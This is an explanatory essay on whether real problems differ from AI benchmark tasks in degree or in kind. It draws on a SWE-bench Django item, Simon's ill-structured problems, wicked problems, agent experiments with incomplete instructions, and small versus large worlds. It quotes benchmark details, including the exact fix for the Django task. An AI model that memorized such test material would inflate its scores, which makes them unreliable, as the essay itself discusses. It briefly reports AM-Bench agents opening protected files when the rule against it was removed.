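# Whether real-world problems differ from AI benchmark tasks in degree or in kind

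## What the question asks

Researchers in artificial intelligence measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks. Each task has fixed instructions, a contained environment and a set scoring rule, so that different AI systems can be compared on the same work. Scores on many benchmarks have risen very fast, but people disagree about what they imply for real-world problems, meaning problems as they arise in work or life before anyone has prepared them for a solver. One view is that real problems differ from benchmark tasks in degree, with more of what those tasks already have, such as length, size and noise, and that more of the same methods would therefore suffice. The opposing view is that they differ in kind, because they have a feature that more of the same methods cannot deal with.

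The dispute concerns AI systems that are already capable. Early in 2025 the essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* opened with a joke by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard mathematics problem, before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the daily work in AI laboratories. In OpenAI's research organization, they put in 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as cited in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People still set the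 priorities there, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### How evaluators score an agent

A language model by itself turns text into text. It becomes an agent when engineers put it inside a program, called a harness, that lets it open files, run commands, look at the results and choose a next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a score always measures the model and the harness together. Each attempt at a task is a trial. At the end of a trial, a grader scores the outcome, which is the state the agent has left behind, not the agent's account of it. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader looks for a reservation in the database. An automatic grader is a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that decides whether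 an answer is right.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often run several trials, and the score depends on how they combine the results. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, which is the relevant figure for a user who can throw away bad answers. It will succeed in all three only about 42% of the time, which matters more to a user who needs the same service every day.

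SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for programming agents. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular open-source projects. They selected those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, of which the best model at the time solved 1.96%. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys later versions, which add other programming languages, images and longer tasks.

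### One bug as a benchmark item and as a maintainer's problem

One of the 2,294 tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Each file uploaded to a Django site has permissions that determine which accounts on the server may read it. On some systems, every account could read small uploaded files (permission code 0o644), but only the owner could read large ones (0o600). If the web server ran under a different account from Django, it could not show the large files to anyone.

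The benchmark item, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-bench instance*, consists of a short problem statement, a snapshot of Django's code and, in this case, a software container to run the code in. The agent has to change the code without seeing the tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, and it passes only if all the tests succeed afterwards. The real fix, Django's *Fixed #30004 -- Changed default FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSION to 0o644*, changed one line of program code, replacing an empty default with 0o644, and one line of the tests, which now require exactly that value. The other 16 lines it added are documentation, which the tests do not cover.

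A problem space is the set of states a solver can consider, together with the moves between them. For the benchmark item, the states are the versions of the frozen code that an agent could produce, the moves are edits and commands, and the goal is any version that passes the hidden tests. This space is enormous but closed, meaning that nobody will add an option or revise the goal while the agent is working.

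Django's maintainers had no such space. Watson (2008), in *uploaded file permissions*, raised the inconsistency ten years before the fix and addressed it with an optional setting that left the default behavior unchanged. Much later, Demidenko reported in *Document changes to file upload permissions in Django 1.11* that saving three images at once produced unreadable files, while saving one or two worked. A maintainer could not tell whether anyone could reproduce this and closed the report for lack of information. Other users then had the same problem, and one traced it to the size of the files and a particular earlier change in the code.

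Even then it was unclear what would count as a fix. One contributor thought it made no sense for permissions to depend on file size. A maintainer replied that the behavior seemed consistent with the original documentation. In *Default upload permissions*, Paroz (2018) asked the other developers to comment on a patch that would guess suitable permissions from the server's settings. Another maintainer, Carlton Gibson, disliked the patch, calling it "too clever, and ultimately not our business". The request for comments drew no replies at first, so the maintainers added a note to the manual.

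A few months later, Arshinov opened the ticket that became the benchmark item, *Set default FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSION to 0o644*, asking only for a clearer warning in the documentation. Gibson proposed changing the default instead, announcing the break with past behavior in the release notes, and giving anyone who relied on the old default a way to restore it. Another developer, who had lost a couple of hours to the problem, strongly supported the change. The next version of Django was already closed to new features, so users didn't get the change until the release of December 2, 2019 (Django, 2019). Mises later reported, in *FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS docs contain outdated note*, that the manual now contradicted itself.

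Arshinov's ticket was originally about documenting the issue, and Gibson gave it its present title once the discussion had gone his way. The benchmark item uses the new title, so an agent reads in the first line the decision that the maintainers took ten years to reach, although the text below is still a request for a warning in the manual. An agent that wrote only that warning would fail. It would also fail if it used 0o664, a value Gibson had suggested as an alternative, or Paroz's patch, which left the default empty. Epoch AI, a research group, calls the setup of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench, realistic because models receive the old code and the issue description, as a maintainer would. For this bug that is only partly right, because the description includes a decision the maintainers reached after they first saw the issue.

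### Three readings of "in kind"

Some people claim that real problems have a feature that more of the same methods cannot handle. This combines a claim about problems with a claim about methods, and they often add a third about what benchmark scores predict. The three claims need different evidence, but people easily take an argument for one as support for the others.

On the structural reading, real problems have a feature that benchmark tasks lack. In the Django case the obvious candidate is the open goal, since the maintainers had to decide what a fix was and the agent does not. Herbert Simon called problems "ill-structured" when their goal, states or moves are not fully defined. Evidence for this reading has to come from comparing prepared tasks with the problems behind them and finding something absent, not just reduced. Many differences fail that test, including how much detail a request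 gives. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of real requests to coding agents state the problem and little else, against 7% of the items in two SWE-bench successors. When they rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by only 6.4 percentage points on average, which is a difference in degree. The same experiments suggest that, for bug fixes, the omission that hurts is the desired behavior. Stating it raised success by 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference.

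OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence for the structural reading. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, for example because hidden tests enforce requirements that the instructions omit, and attributed the problem to the tasks' origins. People wrote the original issues and code changes for each other, often over long exchanges, and without those exchanges the description, code and tests do not always define a coherent task. Most of the tasks were not found to be broken, so the preparation can evidently succeed. But whoever prepared them had to supply a goal or inherit one, and the structural reading is about that requirement.

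The methodological reading is a claim about AI rather than about problems. It holds that present methods would not suffice for real-world problems, even with unlimited additional compute, data or training. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes two versions of the underlying worry. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has said that current models generalize dramatically worse than people do, and that this is fundamental. The experts whose discussion informed *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* were less sure. For many abilities that AI lacks, they could not agree whether it would need a better prompt, the next model or a new architecture, though they broadly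 expected learning on the job and memory to require significant architectural advances.

This reading is hard to confirm, because no finite experiment can show that "no amount" would be enough. The closest evidence would be success on real problems that levels off while compute, data and training keep growing, or a mathematical argument that methods of a given type must fail. The claim also needs a date, because if "present methods" expands to include whatever worked last year, the claim can never be wrong. LeCun and Browning, for example, were writing about training on language alone, and developers already add a good deal of other training, including human feedback on the model's answers.

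The empirical reading is that progress on benchmarks brings no progress on real problems. Few people defend a claim this strong. Mitchell writes that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what a system can do in the real world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how pre-release tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk. Unreliable prediction is a much weaker claim than no connection. Researchers could test the empirical reading by checking whether systems with higher benchmark scores also succeed more often at real work. If they did not, that would support the reading, at least for that benchmark, but the reason would matter. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores can rise because of such memorization,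 which gives no reason to expect improvement at real work.

The structural reading can be true while the other two are false. For example, practice for a driving test held in daylight may well make people better at driving at night, even though the test includes no night driving. The closest thing to a demonstration of this with AI comes from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems and also tracks how long and how untidy a task they can manage (their "time horizon" and the task's "messiness"). METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR scaled the results to that figure.

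Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did. Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The real problem therefore includes a maintainer's judgment, which the benchmark item lacks, as the structural reading requires. But the share of changes that maintainers would merge also rose as newer models came out, which the empirical reading rules out. That share may have risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers that result weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best of their day.

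The study doesn't support the methodological reading either. The gains came from successive language models, and METR explicitly does not claim a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises after review, and METR thinks better prompting would probably remove many of the remaining faults. But five models can't show where the gains will stop, so someone who holds the methodological reading can accept all of the study's numbers and still expect a ceiling.

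The main reply to all claims of a difference in kind is abstraction, which means replacing a problem with a simpler one that leaves out detail, solving that, and applying the solution to the original. The Django item is an abstraction of the maintainers' bug. People disagree about how often an abstraction keeps what matters, and about who or what has to make it.

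## Problems whose goals and options are not fully stated

The question of who prepares a problem for a machine is much older than SWE-bench. Simon, an economist and psychologist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that AI faces no special barrier when a problem's goal, states or moves are undefined.

Before Simon took up the subject, his colleague Walter Reitman had given the first extensive account of what he called ill-defined problems, based partly on a record of a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue. The composer started with hardly any constraint except that the result had to be a fugue, and generated the others along the way. Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator, had called a problem ill-structured when a solver has only weak methods for it, meaning general ones that use little knowledge of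 the subject. Simon objected that "ill-structured" is a leftover category that, like "UFO", covers whatever nobody has explained yet. Such a category can shrink, but it is very hard to prove it empty. He wanted a description of the features these problems have, as well as the ones they lack.

### Simon's six criteria

Simon collected six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. He treated them as matters of degree and as relative to the power of the solver.

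1. There is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. A problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider.
3. The space can also represent the moves, including illegal ones that the solver might want to think about.
4. Anything the solver could learn about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
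6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Even when proving a theorem in formal logic, where a proof checker supplies the test and there is no outside world to get wrong, a good solver may use ideas that the original problem space leaves out, such as an analogy with another proof. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard and the solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. If the states are arrangements of dominoes, a solver can search for a very long time. Someone who thinks about color can see without searching that the task is impossible, because each domino covers one red and one black square and the missing corners are the same color.

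The space of arrangements does not include color, so a solver that uses color is bringing in a new idea. If a well-structured problem is one where the solver may not bring in anything new, then hard theorems are ill-structured, at least for solvers that need such an idea. Simon did not consider bringing in new ideas especially human, since some programs of his day could already use analogies.

In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it. A program therefore has to maximize an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose. The player can't take a move back, and the opponent may not reply as expected. Choosing a single move can be a well-structured problem, but over a whole game the player has to keep redefining the problem.

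Simon concluded that the world presents us with ill-structured problems, which become well-structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. This is a large concession to people who think benchmark tasks are unlike real problems. Some critics went further and said that the real problem solving happens during the preparation. Simon and Newell replied that, if this were true, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the same problem space for the rest. But a second game of chess is not trivial for someone who has already learned the rules. Simon still granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured.

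### How an architect gets from a house to a heating system

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house without copying a standard plan. There is no definite test for a good house. Nobody could list all the structures and materials an architect might consider, among which Simon includes ice and camel's hides. (Settings where such a list is impossible are called "large worlds" and are a separate subject.) The architect also can't perfectly predict the finished building from drawings and models. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody foresaw how New York's air would change the color of the Seagram Building.

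In Simon's example, the architect still gets started, with a number of rooms and a budget from the client. The architect remembers what to settle early when designing a house, such as the lot, the style and the number of stories, and a rough order for the work. They then divide the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. When they reach the heating, they get the requirements from memory or a handbook. The system must keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, with a known rate of heat loss through the walls. The heating is now a problem with a test and a manageable set of options.

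Simon thought a machine could do this with two components. One is an ordinary problem solver, like his and Newell's early General Problem Solver, which works on the current small problem. The other is a recognition system that monitors the work. When it recognizes a familiar feature, it retrieves related information from memory and adds new constraints, subgoals or options to the problem space. The space keeps changing, but at each moment it is small and clear. A robot could handle surprises from its surroundings in the same way. Gathering all the relevant knowledge at the start would not help much, because a solver that handles a few items at a time would still have to find the right ones when it needed them.

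The procedure can go wrong where the parts affect each other. For example, a late decision about windows could invalidate the heating calculation, and the architect may not notice, having forgotten the reasons behind it. Simon's remedy is to divide the work where the parts interact least, an idea that has also been developed mathematically. Large organizations make the coordination explicit. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set the speed, armor and range, naval constructors sketched the hull, and then specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes, wireless and other areas added their parts. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Their requirements usually conflicted near the end, and they met to work out compromises.

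From cases like these, Simon inferred that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in how much knowledge is relevant to them, and that AI would need no new kind of mechanism to handle them. That is a difference in degree, in both the problems and the methods. He thought AI programs in 1973 lacked a very large memory from which they could draw the right item at the right moment, something language models now come close to having.

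The argument has two gaps, though. Simon's paper leaves out perception and most of the difficulty of understanding instructions. The more serious gap is that recognition can only retrieve a criterion that already exists somewhere. Recognition explains how the torpedo specialists' requirements got into the battleship's design, but not how the people around the table knew which compromise would "least impair the value of the ship", since they had to decide what they valued.

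### Wicked problems

In the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973) centered their argument on that second gap in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, were concerned with public policy problems, such as where to build a freeway or what to do about poverty. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones like an equation or a chess puzzle, and listed ten features that distinguish them, three of which matter most for AI.

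A wicked problem has no stopping rule. A chess puzzle ends at checkmate, but a planner working on poverty can always do more, and stops when time, money or patience runs out. An AI agent therefore can't tell from the problem itself when its work is good enough. The lack of a stopping rule is probably the least troublesome of the three features, because someone can impose a limit from outside, and Simon's architect stops for much the same reason.

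People also judge proposed solutions as better or worse rather than true or false, and their judgments differ with their interests and values. Rittel and Webber wrote that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so talk of an "optimal" solution makes little sense without severe qualifications. Simon's recognition system doesn't resolve this, because a planner can find out exactly what every resident wants and still not know whose wishes should prevail. Writing a scoring rule for the freeway requires taking a position on that question, which is one reason some work has no automatic grader.

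Finally, planners can't try out a solution in the real world without lasting consequences. If a city builds a freeway to see how it works, removing it won't undo the effects, because by then people will have moved house and businesses will have closed. Many AI systems improve by attempting a task thousands of times, which is practical when a failed attempt uses only computing time. Chess moves are irrevocable too, as Simon pointed out, but the players can set up the pieces again. A planner can't reset a city, and can at best experiment on a simulation that may be wrong.

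The Django maintainers' bug was slightly wicked in this sense. A new default for file permissions suited some users and disrupted other users' setups, so no test could have shown that it was correct. But the maintainers could offer a setting that restored the old behavior, which made the change easier to reverse than building a freeway usually is.

All this is good support for the structural reading of "in kind" but much weaker support for the methodological reading, which is about the limits of present AI methods. Human planners face the same three difficulties and have no method that removes them. If a city can settle a freeway's route only through argument and a vote, no AI system can calculate the right route, but an AI system might still draft better options than the planners do.

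### What designers and puzzle solvers do differently

Simon and his opponents argued mostly from examples. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, found no empirical studies of the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, so he did one. He examined 16 records of people thinking aloud while working. Twelve came from professional architects, mechanical engineers and designers of teaching materials, and four were puzzle sessions that Newell and Simon had published in 1972. He presented results for five people, one designer from each profession and two students solving a puzzle.

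The architect had two to three hours to design an automated post office for the Berkeley campus. The students had to replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a digit to make the sum correct, given that D is 5. Goel divided the transcripts into short statements, about eight seconds each for the designers, and coded the source of each. Explicit deduction produced 1.3% of the designers' statements and 41% of the puzzle solvers'. Most of the designers' statements seemed to come from memory, often with modification, or from looser kinds of inference.

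He also looked at how people divided each problem into modules. The architect's solution had 34, such as the roof, the doors and the flow of traffic. Those modules have 1,122 possible links between them, counting each direction separately, and the architect made 7.4% of them. The puzzle had six modules, one for each column of the sum, and one of the students made 20% of the 30 possible links. Goel explains the difference by saying that the links in a puzzle are logical. A digit carried from one column necessarily changes the next, whereas a designer has some freedom to choose which connections to consider.

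Those percentages are easy to misread because the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of modules, so a large design will tend to look sparse. The architect had to keep track of about 83 links, or 2.4 per module, while the student had six, or one per module.

Goel also observed that designers sometimes stopped and tried to change the problem, by altering the client's expectations or the constraints until the task fitted a solution they already knew how to produce. This is harder to explain by the size of the problem. Changing the problem can be part of an architect's work, as when an architect persuades a client to renovate instead of building, but a student who changes a sum has not solved the one assigned.

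A sample of five people can show that such differences occur, but not how common they are or what causes them. The gap in deduction is still too wide to dismiss. The designers were experienced professionals, while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates. The figures for modules and links come from only one designer and one puzzle solver. Goel also picked prototypes from the two ends of the range, which makes any contrast as sharp as possible and reveals little about work in between, such as fixing a bug.

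The results also do not necessarily contradict Simon. Designers who rely on memory far more than deduction are doing roughly what his recognition system was meant to do. Goel also conceded that the two kinds of problem space are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description. Simon's claim was about the basic mechanisms, so both men could be right.

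### Who does the structuring

Roitblat updates an old criticism, arguing that people turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones and leave AI models the easy part. He calls models' dependence on this human work "anthropogenic debt." Besides the adjustment of parameters during training, which he credits to the model, he lists 17 human contributions to a generative model's success, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the choice of problems and the prompt.

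One of Roitblat's examples is the Bongard problem, a visual puzzle that shows two groups of six drawings and asks what the first group shares and the second lacks. The possible answers are open-ended. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to solve a version of these problems, but only after he replaced the open question with a choice between two images and trained the network on a million pictures built from 24 basic kinds of shape. Roitblat credits the result mostly to Kharagorgiev rather than to the network, which seems fair.

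The whole list may not deserve the same treatment. An engineer who chose the number of layers in a language model did so once, before anyone had asked the model about Django, and that choice did not structure the Django bug. Simon and Newell's old reply applies here, because a general preparation that serves millions of different tasks can't contain the solution to each of them. Roitblat also stresses that a correct answer does not reveal how the solver reached it. He uses this against claims that models reason, but it is an equal obstacle to his own claim that they only paraphrase their training data.

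Only two of the items, the choice of problem and the prompt, concern particular problems, and researchers can test how much of that work agents can take over. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted information from the instructions for tasks in three agent benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions. They then let agents question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. On a set of tasks involving many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete versions when it couldn't ask questions, and on 78% when it could. It had succeeded on all of the complete versions, partly because the researchers had selected tasks that it could do. On programming tasks, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, about the level it reached with complete instructions.

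An agent can help structure a problem by noticing what is missing and getting someone to supply it. Planning may help it notice gaps. In a comparison of four ways of prompting GPT-5.2, the agents that had to write a plan asked the most questions, although the simplest prompt had the highest overall success rate.

Agents from late 2025 had poor judgment about when to ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied that information at fixed points in a run instead of letting the agents decide when to ask. On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 80% for agents that knew it from the start. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded 50% of the time, and those that learned it 70% of the way through did no better than agents that never learned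 it. Learning a missing data source still helped up to about halfway. When the researchers let three models choose when to ask on a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, when learning the goal would already have lost most of its value.

In ordinary use, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

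These findings count against Roitblat's claim that models contribute only the final, easy step, but not against the part about choosing problems, since people still set the priorities even at OpenAI. Reformulation is also largely unmeasured. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, the simulated user could restore a deleted instruction, but an agent had no way to persuade that user to change the task, which Goel's designers tried to do with their clients.

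### Agents with part of the instructions missing

The largest and most recent of these experiments is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which took 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio, repairing a network connection and scheduling meetings, from two existing benchmarks. It has one complete version and six incomplete versions of each task, 288 incomplete versions in all. Each incomplete version has ambiguous or missing information about the goal, the context (for example, which data source to trust) or the constraints on what the agent is allowed to do.

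One task was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the ambiguous version, the agent had to pick "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with no goal, the request named the file without saying what to do with it. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total. They scored completion and compliance with the constraints separately, always against the complete version of the task. A run counted as a success only if it passed on both.

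| Information given to the agent | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

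On average, success fell from 76.5% to about 20%. A missing goal mostly stopped agents from finishing. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before but broke rules they had not seen.

The zero in the last row reflects a missing rule more than the agent's judgment. In the scheduling task, the complete instructions forbid the agent to open certain protected files. The version without constraints drops that rule and encourages the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", so an agent that follows this advice and opens the files fails. Many people would fail the same way. The low completion rates also need careful interpretation, because agents could ask for clarification but nobody replied. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask what to do with the file scored the same as one that gave up.

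Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. Wherever an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with the same system's average on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, success rose to only 3.2%, because agents seldom ask about a rule when they have no sign that it exists. The estimate is generous because it assumes that a reply would supply all the missing information.

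How often an agent asked depended more on the harness than on the model. In one harness, NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. This is a problem for the methodological reading, because engineers can change the behavior considerably without changing the model. However, scores on complete tasks were a poor guide to scores on incomplete ones. The two OpenAI models in the study ranked first and second of five with full instructions, but fourth and last on the incomplete versions.

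The drop of more than 50 percentage points is much larger than the 6.4 points that Kim and colleagues measured when they shortened programming tasks to the length of real requests. Part of the difference is probably due to how much of the missing information an agent could find elsewhere. A real code repository contains many clues about what the program should do. In AM-Bench, the researchers also weakened the clues in the tool descriptions and the tools' responses, so that an agent could not easily use them to recover what the request left out. Simon would have expected something like this, because in his account the solver's surroundings act as a second memory, and an incomplete request does little harm when the surroundings supply the missing information.

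In all 288 cases, though, a complete specification existed, and the graders used it. The agents had to recover a goal that somebody already had. Django's maintainers spent years working out what their goal should be, and Rittel and Webber's planners may never agree on one. A benchmark made by deleting instructions can't include problems like these, because they never had complete instructions.

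## Worlds in which the relevant possibilities cannot be listed

For many real problems, nobody could write complete instructions, because nobody can list everything that might matter. The statistician L. J. Savage thought his own 1954 theory of rational choice did not cover such cases. Several critics of AI have since built on his distinction between "small" and "large" worlds, and they make the strongest claims that real problems differ in kind from anything a computer can handle.

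### Savage's omelet

Jeffrey (2022), in *Savage's Omelet*, quotes the only example in Savage's book. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The consequence of each act depends on the state of the world, here the condition of the sixth egg.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
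| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

The cook gives each state a probability and each consequence a utility, a number for how good it is. An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the matching state. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. In LMU Munich's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, the egg is good with probability 0.8. The bowl has a utility of 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is bad, and the saucer has 4 and 3. The expected utility is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8 for the bowl and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 for the saucer.

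When the options are tied, any factor missing from the table could break the tie. The lecturer mentions what else there is to eat, whether the detergent is running out, and whether the cook plans to leave the dishes for a roommate. The cook could add these to the table, but each addition raises more questions of the same sort.

Savage's theory needs the whole list of states because he defined an act as a function from states to consequences, as Gaifman and Liu explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. A missing state has no probability, and no act has a consequence there. New evidence doesn't fix this, since updating only moves probability among the states already on the list. The cook could add a row for "something else happens" and guess its probability, but would have no idea what each act would then lead to, and so would have no utility to multiply by that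 probability.

Savage used two proverbs to explain where the theory applies. In a small world a person can always look before leaping, but a large world, according to *Making decisions in large worlds*, has some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. Savage thought it "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or a game of chess by looking before leaping. His son quotes the passage in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

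No one can plan for every possibility in a chess game or a picnic, but the reasons differ. A chess player could in principle list every legal continuation but lacks the time. Someone planning a picnic has no complete list of what could happen. Rain is an obvious possibility, but a wedding party in the same meadow may not occur to anyone. More computing power clearly helps with chess, but people disagree about whether any amount would be enough for the picnic.

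### Knowing what to ignore

The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. A program that reasons in formal logic has to be told that painting a door doesn't move it. Any action leaves almost everything unchanged, and writing all of that down would be laborious. Philosophers, notably Daniel Dennett, broadened this into the question of how a reasoner can know what to ignore without first considering it.

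The picnic planner should check the weather and ignore the number of blades of grass in the meadow. But to dismiss the grass as irrelevant, the planner apparently has to think about it, and there are endlessly many other facts to dismiss. A list of irrelevant facts would not help, because the planner would have to read it. The list would also go out of date, since wasps hardly matter until a guest turns out to be allergic. Rules of thumb such as "check the weather" are quicker, but the planner still has to recognize when each rule applies.

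### The argument that algorithms never leave a small world

Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) and, with Riedl and colleagues, in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that living things constantly deal with this problem and that algorithms cannot. Much of the argument comes from biology.

1. An algorithm exists in a closed small world made up of its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. People supply all of these, and its goal, so every problem it can meet is already well defined.
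2. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody can state in advance which features will be relevant.
3. Before it can solve a problem, an organism therefore has to pick out what is relevant, and so turn an ill-defined problem into a defined one. Jaeger and colleagues call this "relevance realization."
4. No algorithm can do this. Looking for the relevant features is itself a search, which needs a defined search space, and defining that space is another problem of the same kind, without end.
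5. Organisms can do it because they must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, which makes some things good for them and others bad. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm.
6. Relevance realization is therefore not computation, and no algorithm can reproduce it completely.

None of this requires a brain. The authors' simplest example is a bacterium that swims toward nutrients and away from toxins.

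Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, had already made a related argument about the uses of objects. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. They claim that nobody can list all such uses in advance, not that the uses are infinite. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since a block heavy enough to hold down paper may not have a corner that can crack a coconut. They hold that an algorithm can only deduce from the categories it starts with, so it can't improvise new uses for objects.

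They imagine a robot whose goal is to open a coconut and which has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it would also register that the block can be pushed to the left, and it couldn't tell which discovery was useful. If opening the coconut takes several such discoveries, the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one, so it can't improve step by step. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck, or because somebody had programmed in the knowledge it needed.

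### Is a system that learns still closed?

The structural claim that the world is large is hard to dispute, but the argument depends mostly on methodological claims about algorithms. Simon, for one, agreed that problems have to be defined before anyone can solve them but denied that defining them required anything a machine lacked.

It is easy to see why a chess program counts as closed, but harder to see why an agent that learns, searches the web and takes input from a camera does. Roli and colleagues point out in reply that a learning program finds correlations only among variables its designers have defined, and improves only by a measure they have chosen. If the designers supply several ways of framing a problem, with rules for switching between them, Jaeger and colleagues count that as one larger frame. Jaeger also notes that a robot's sensors pass on information in a format that people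 have fixed.

These are fair descriptions of present systems, but "closed" could mean either that a system's inputs come from a fixed set or that someone has listed the situations those inputs can describe. A language model is closed in the first sense, because its inputs are always sequences from a fixed vocabulary. That doesn't mean anyone has listed what those sequences can describe, which includes anything a person can put into writing, such as a bug in a program that did not exist when the model was trained. A human eye is also closed in the first sense, since it has a few types of receptor that respond only to certain wavelengths. Jaeger's answer is that an organism grows its own eyes, while people have to give a robot its cameras. Another argument would be needed to show that where the equipment came from limits what a system can learn with it.

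Roli and colleagues also conclude too quickly that if the possibilities can't be listed, no algorithm can handle them. A program doesn't need a list of the cases it will face, only a procedure for whichever case arrives. Spam filters sort emails even though nobody has listed all possible emails. The filters make mistakes, but so do organisms, and Jaeger and colleagues require only that an organism's choice be good enough.

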